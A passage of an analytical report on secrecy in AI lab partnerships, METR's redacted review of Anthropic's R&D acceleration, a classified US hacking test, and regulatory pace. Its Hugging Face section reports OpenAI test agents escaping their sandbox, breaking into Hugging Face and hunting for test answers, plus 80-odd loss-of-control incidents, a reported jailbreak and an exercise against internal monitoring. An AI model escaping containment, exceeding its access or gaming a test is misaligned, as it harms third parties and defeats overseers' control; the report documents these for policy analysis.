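In interviews, Katila and colleagues found that corporate investors often prefer to stay off a start-up's board, because a director has a legal duty to the start-up that may conflict with the investor's own interests. Amazon and Google have no seats on Anthropic's board, which the CMA counted as a limit on Google's power. The arrangement may also suit both companies, since they have less control over Anthropic but no such duty to it.

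The finding about timing fits the two largest partnerships. OpenAI made its deal with Microsoft in 2019, before it had a product to sell, and over the following years gave Microsoft extensive rights. Anthropic already had a model on the market when it made its deal with Amazon in 2023, and it kept its technology to itself. But Anthropic could also bargain harder because Google wanted to invest too, and two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

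The study is a limited guide to AI. The average round raised about $4 million, and the measure of secrecy came from a survey of whole industries, not of the start-ups. Katila and colleagues studied how ties form, so their results do not show how often investors copied a start-up or whether secrecy made the ties last.

Ties between direct competitors are common in AI, even though the fear of copying should be greatest there. Anthropic rents machines from SpaceXAI, and Google supplies OpenAI. Secrecy seems to affect what rivals share more than whether they deal with each other, since renting compute reveals much less than licensing a model. *Swimming with sharks in Europe* examines how legal protection, timing and social connections help start-ups accept investors from their own industry, who might copy them. In AI, the shortage of compute probably makes labs more willing to accept that risk.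 Labs may still have turned down other deals for fear of copying, but such refusals rarely become public.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

A lab that wants to keep its methods from rivals has a reason to keep them out of public reports, where regulators could read them. The clearest recent example involves METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR data on its training, compute and unreleased models, and let METR interview its staff.

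METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive.

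The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information it was removing "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

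Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

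This is a good reason to hide training methods, which a rival could copy, but a weaker reason to hide how much a model's scores improved. Outsiders don't know how much of the redacted evidence was of each kind. They also can't tell how much Anthropic was protecting safety and how much it was protecting its business, because both gave it a reason to redact.

An earlier document shows how much a public version can leave out. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's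 own indicators.

The public statement fairly summarized the central estimate but left out the doubt. This mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed that threshold. Readers of the public report did not learn this until November.

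### Does secrecy make ties more conditional?

METR's work with the labs suggests that secrecy does change how ties form and last, at least when the access is deep. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it left out some long extracts from the model's reasoning and other details. METR's Lucas Sato said the omissions didn't affect the conclusions. For a later study of AI agents inside companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. In return, they could decide which of that evidence METR published, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic's redactions in November were more extensive than those in the GPT-5 evaluation, but METR had also seen much more.

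The conditions did not end the relationship. METR's publications list includes six other reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and security systems in 2026. In one of these, a staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. Without the right to redact, Anthropic might have allowed much less access.

METR's funding gives it some independence. It is funded by donations, with about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that labs give METR access to their models and let it use them for free. METR cannot get this access elsewhere, which limits how hard it can bargain over redactions.

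The labs also have a security reason for setting conditions, because every outsider who holds a lab's secrets is another possible target. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later searched its internet-facing systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### How open are the labs in general?

One nonprofit's dealings with a few labs are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured companies' openness since 2023. Their latest index, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, risks and environmental impact. The average score was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

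The fall may exaggerate how much companies changed. The researchers added new indicators, made several others harder to satisfy, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. xAI and Midjourney scored only 14 each. Leaving those two out would raise the average to about 45. (One of the researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, but Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, say they had finalised the scores by then.)

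Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company values it, not on industry-wide incentives. If so, a regulator that relies on voluntary disclosure will learn most about the companies that are already the most open. The index appeared in December 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect and before the European Commission could enforce its rules, so a later edition could show whether legal duties change this. It also counts only what companies publish, so it would miss anything they tell a government in confidence.

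### A secret threshold for testing

Governments keep secrets of their own. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered several agencies to design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out a process with four steps:

1. The agencies build the test and choose the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other security and technology officials.
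3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models, and a developer breaks no rule if it never asks whether its model qualifies.

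Because the threshold is classified, developers have to ask the government whether their models meet it, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a lab might not learn exactly why its model qualified.

Labs may feel less free to opt out of the process than the order implies. TechTarget questions whether it will be voluntary in practice for companies that want government contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the government's suspension of access to an Anthropic model might affect other companies' compliance.

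According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), a White House official said that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and that talks about the next steps had begun. Wang reports that the White House kept the document private and did not disclose the measures the tests would use. A lab outside the talks therefore could not tell what it was being invited to join.

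### Is the secrecy justified?

There is a good security case for classifying the test. A published list of hacking tasks would show attackers which abilities worry the government most, and perhaps which defences are weak. Labs could also train their models on the tasks, or to score just below the threshold. A lab may also lend an unreleased model more readily if it trusts the government not to reveal what the model can do. The order provides for confidentiality, limits on use and protection for intellectual property, so the government's access is conditional too.

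Some security risks remain even with secrecy. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become targets.

The arrangement also concentrates power in one agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, CAISI's parent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

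The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which was fighting Anthropic in court when Trump signed the order. An agency in that position could judge a model fairly, but outsiders would have no way to check.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that would keep the test secret. Research centres that do classified work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluations, but government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation admits that another assessor would take time and money, but argues that these centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

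The research centres would be independent of the labs because their contracts restrict outside work, but less independent of the government because the Defense Department sponsors them. The second proposal has fewer drawbacks. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and a hospital group or bank that doesn't get it currently has no published standard it can use to challenge the decision. Publishing that standard would reveal nothing about how the government tests models for hacking.

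### Do regulators learn more slowly?

The effect of secrecy depends on the regulator. Confidentiality can help a testing centre learn faster, because labs will show it things they would never publish, such as the unprotected models they have lent CAISI.

What one agency learns in confidence may not reach the others. California's officials, competition authorities and members of Congress cannot easily use classified findings, and legislators have little evidence about whether voluntary testing works. The EU's AI Office learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The CMA learned of Google's extra rights in Anthropic about 18 months after the companies agreed on them.

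Regulators learned late in these cases, but secrecy may not have been the only reason. The CMA had not yet begun examining Google's partnership with Anthropic, and OpenAI may not have understood at first what its agents had done.

### What a stock-market listing reveals

On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic disclosed that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, as SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reports. A company can have US securities regulators review a draft in private, but must publish its prospectus before selling shares to the public.

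Anthropic's prospectus revealed more about its ties to cloud providers than competition authorities had published in several years of work. It listed the contracts' minimum payments, end dates and termination rights. Securities law can also force disclosure soon after a deal. A company listed in the US normally has four business days to report a new contract on which its business substantially depends.

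The rules still allow some secrecy. Companies can black out terms whose disclosure would harm them competitively, as Amazon and OpenAI did with the milestone that triggers much of Amazon's investment. Investors and safety regulators also need different information. A prospectus has to describe important risks to the business, but it does not have to include the results of a test for dangerous abilities.

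A stock market listing can also change a company's ties by disclosing their terms. Amazon and Google can now each see how much Anthropic promised the other and when each contract ends, and can use those figures in their next negotiations with Anthropic. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so it can still keep more of its terms from rival suppliers.

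## Does rapid progress in AI change how ties form and last?

Many of the terms that bind labs, cloud providers and governments are secret, but the dates of the main events in 2026 are public. Officials sought closer ties with labs after models showed new abilities, and Anthropic rushed to find more compute after demand for Claude jumped. Both patterns fit the idea that rapid progress changes ties, but the order of events doesn't prove cause, so the reasons people gave at the time matter.

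| Date in 2026 | Official step | Did officials name an AI event as the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Treasury and Federal Reserve warn bank chiefs about Anthropic's Mythos model | Yes |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with three more companies | No |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on testing models' hacking abilities | Not in the order itself |
| June | Commerce Department cuts off foreign access to two Anthropic models | Yes, a reported way around their safeguards |
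| Early August | White House finishes its voluntary testing framework | No; the June order had set the deadline |
| August | Fifteen states demand answers from OpenAI | Yes, the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Yes, the same break-in |

### Mythos and the banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, in which companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase would use Mythos to secure important software (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon, which already sold Claude through its Bedrock service, offered Mythos there to approved customers the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

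Also on 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest US banks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs* cites people familiar with the meeting, who said it was meant to ensure that the banks knew about Mythos and were protecting their systems. Anthropic had briefed officials before the announcement, which helps explain how they could respond the same day. Business Standard's *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026) gives another reason, that most of the bankers were already in Washington.

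Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the link in a Fox News interview, according to *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü* (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026). He listed the delay of Mythos's public release among the steps officials were taking. Anthropic had already decided to hold the model back, so it is unclear how much the government contributed to the delay. Canada's central bank also met with the country's large banks about the model. Canadian officials had no American election to consider, so their response is further evidence that the model itself caused the alarm.

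Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them from sending money.

Officials soon wanted a say in who could use Mythos. *AI #166*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, reports that Anthropic planned in late April to expand access from about 50 companies to about 120, and that the White House in effect vetoed the plan. One reason was fear that the government would not get enough use of the model. Anthropic was short of compute, so each new customer could leave less for public agencies. The shortage that tied Anthropic to its cloud providers thus also affected its relationship with the government.

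Project Glasswing has outlasted the model that prompted it. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access to newer models such as Mythos 5.1.

### From testing agreements to an executive order

On 4 May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order to review new models before release. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* reports that officials had already briefed leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An unnamed White House official called talk of an order "speculation". Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) linked the idea to Mythos and noted that other developers would soon have similar models and might be less careful with them.

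CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the next day. Mythos may have sped them up but probably did not prompt them, because agreements like these usually take more than a few weeks to negotiate. The timing suggests a link, and CAISI's director spoke of "a critical moment", but NIST's announcement does not mention the model. NIST attributes the changes to the older agreements to the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

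Trump postponed the executive order on 21 May, the day he was due to sign it. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had each spoken to him over the previous night and morning. Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, although the measures in the leaked draft were voluntary. Twelve days later, he signed a nearly identical text (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

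The delay did change one important term, how long the government could have a new model before other trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and the signed order cut this to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The order refers only to "new national security considerations" and does not mention Mythos (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot*, gave three reasons the administration changed course: Mythos had alarmed security officials, other countries were writing AI rules, and Sacks had left in March. All three fit the dates, but only Mythos explains well why the order is mainly about hacking and computer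 security. Sacks's departure may explain why the idea got as far as a draft.

The clearest case of cause and effect that month came when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a reported jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. The department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access, and Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

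### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI agents find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's own investigation, which recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The investigators believe the agents guessed that the platform held the answers to their test and went looking for them instead of solving the tasks. The agents found two flaws in the software that processes datasets, one of which exposed passwords and other credentials. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack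 on 16 July, and OpenAI described its agents' role five days later.

The June order set the deadline for the White House's August framework before any agent escaped, giving agencies 60 days, which ended on 1 August. Stanciuc notes that the framework came weeks after the attack, which might still have changed its contents. Outsiders cannot check, because the framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It would reportedly exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption could matter more as those models improve.

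The states reacted to the attack more directly. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, citing the attack as its reason, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November, exactly four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

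CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. It replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

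California is suing OpenAI under existing law rather than waiting for a new AI law. It is using its Unfair Competition Law and the old legal idea of a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or many people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the penalty sought at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be only $400,000. OpenAI has more to fear from the other remedies. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) explains that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

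The federal government did not create a binding tie with the labs in response. Officials circulated a draft order for a body through which AI companies would regulate themselves, but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September the White House announced another order and the voluntary accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

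### Elections and China

Voters' worries could explain some of this official activity, even if no particular model or accident prompted it. Democrats and Republicans both raised concerns about AI when Bessent testified to a House committee on 15 September, seven weeks before the midterm elections (Williams (2026), in *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*). But those worries partly reflect what AI systems had done that year, so the elections are not a fully separate cause. The elections may have made politicians more willing to respond to events they would otherwise have left to officials.

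Electoral pressure explains the first and last steps in the table less well. Bessent and Powell met the bankers in private, seven months before the vote. Bonta sued two weeks after the vote, although the October subpoena came before it.

Rivalry with China mostly worked against government testing. Trump gave it as the reason for postponing the May order, and the administration had long argued that regulation would slow American companies in that race. The rivalry helps explain why the testing scheme is voluntary and why the government's early access is shorter than the 90 days in the draft, but not why an administration that had opposed such schemes produced one in the spring of 2026.

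### A surge in compute deals

AI progress can also change ties by increasing customer demand. Anthropic signed compute deals worth $517 billion in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. That averages about $47 billion a month, more than six times what the company spent on compute in all of 2025. The Information reports that Anthropic rushed to sign deals because it was surprised in 2026 by demand for Claude Code, a programming agent, and Cowork, a similar tool for office work.

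Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) also described a change of strategy in May, when news of the $200 billion Google deal emerged. Until then, Anthropic had been fairly cautious compared with the largest technology companies. Semafor suggested that Anthropic might be running short of compute.

Surprise demand can explain why Anthropic rented SpaceX's machines in May and made costly short-term purchases in the third quarter, because it needed that capacity immediately. It cannot explain the $30 billion Azure deal, which came earlier, in November 2025. Customer demand is also only part of why Anthropic needs compute, since most of its compute does not serve customers. Sales growth probably helped Anthropic get its longest contracts by persuading suppliers and lenders that it could pay.

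Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were also expanding, and planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Anthropic would probably have bought much more compute even if demand had grown only as fast as it expected, though it might have avoided renting from a direct rival.

Anthropic accepted both the cancellable SpaceX contract and a commitment to Amazon that lasts until 2036, so faster growth did not simply make contracts shorter.

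### How fast is AI compared with a contract or a law?

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the "time horizon" of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

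If the trend held, growth over any period would be:

growth factor = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Period | Example of that length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Time allowed for the August framework | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | From disclosure of the break-in to California's lawsuit | 1.1 | 2.2 times |
| 18 months | Delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect | 5 | 32 times |
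| 2 years | From the EU AI Act becoming law to enforcement against model providers | 6.7 | About 100 times |
| 10 years | A long compute contract | 33 | About 11 billion times |

After 18 months, the length of task a model can complete would grow from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. A regulator who began writing a rule for the earlier models would finish it around the time the later ones arrived. The ten-year figure is absurd as a forecast, which shows that such a trend can't reliably be extended very far.

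Even 18 months may be too far ahead to predict. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart of time horizons used to measure progress might soon be obsolete. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, but cautioned that it might not extend to tasks where correct answers are hard to verify.

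Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that work inside companies is much messier than a benchmark and citing data from OpenAI and Google that show AI completing far shorter tasks there. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. This is a strong objection to treating 32 as a measure of how much more useful AI will be, but a weaker one for hacking, because an agent can try repeatedly and see at once whether it has broken in.

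Rapid progress in AI threatens long compute contracts less than their length suggests. Anthropic is paying for machines that can run any model it chooses, so a better model does not make the contract obsolete, though ageing chips or weak demand could make it a bad bargain. Terms that depend on what AI can do are the most exposed to progress. Microsoft and OpenAI dropped their AGI clause once a declaration of AGI no longer seemed remote, but kept the rest of their partnership.

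Legal thresholds have a similar weakness. California's threshold stays at 10^26 operations until someone changes it, while labs may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The June order avoids this by letting the National Security Agency set the threshold, but keeps it secret.

Testing agreements are easier still to revise. NIST says that CAISI's were drafted with the flexibility to respond to advances in AI. But partners can also quickly abandon agreements that are this easy to rewrite. The UK institute missed at least one important model in September but was testing another from the same lab by November. Politics may have played a part, because thezvi reported in *AI #188*, around the start of October, that the White House was cutting the institute off.

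### Can the law keep pace?

In May, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the government's difficulty: "The technology is moving extremely fast, and there are few formal procedures". He added that officials also did not want to regulate too much (Newsmax, *Trump Team Weighs Limited AI Oversight*, 2026). People usually conclude that law will always lag behind AI, because models change several times while legislators debate a single bill.

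In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to doubt this. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital or bank has to test a new system, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If they are right, regulators have more time than METR's trend implies, at least for rules about how organisations use AI. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which fits Naam's evidence.

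The break-in at Hugging Face is a difficult case for that argument. No customer had adopted the agents responsible, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. The harm came from a test inside a lab, so slow adoption did not prevent it. In a later episode described in California's complaint, an agent escaped on 20 September and OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the training run went on for two hours before people intervened. No regulator could respond that quickly, so a rule can help only if it makes the lab put safeguards in place beforehand.

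Slow organisational change is a danger in cyber defence. Mythos could find software flaws faster than many companies could fix them, and Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders a head start. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks, and their argument supports acting early in this area.

Officials can also act faster when they don't need new powers. The Treasury could call in the banks on the day of an announcement, and California could sue within four months under laws much older than frontier AI. Legislatures can save time by borrowing from one another. Illinois passed SB 315 in May, the same month Trump shelved the first version of the federal order. thezvi's *AI #170* describes the bill as a variation on the California and New York laws with a requirement for outside audits. Congress has been much slower, but lobbying, party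 divisions and the difficulty of passing any bill would delay it even if AI were not advancing.
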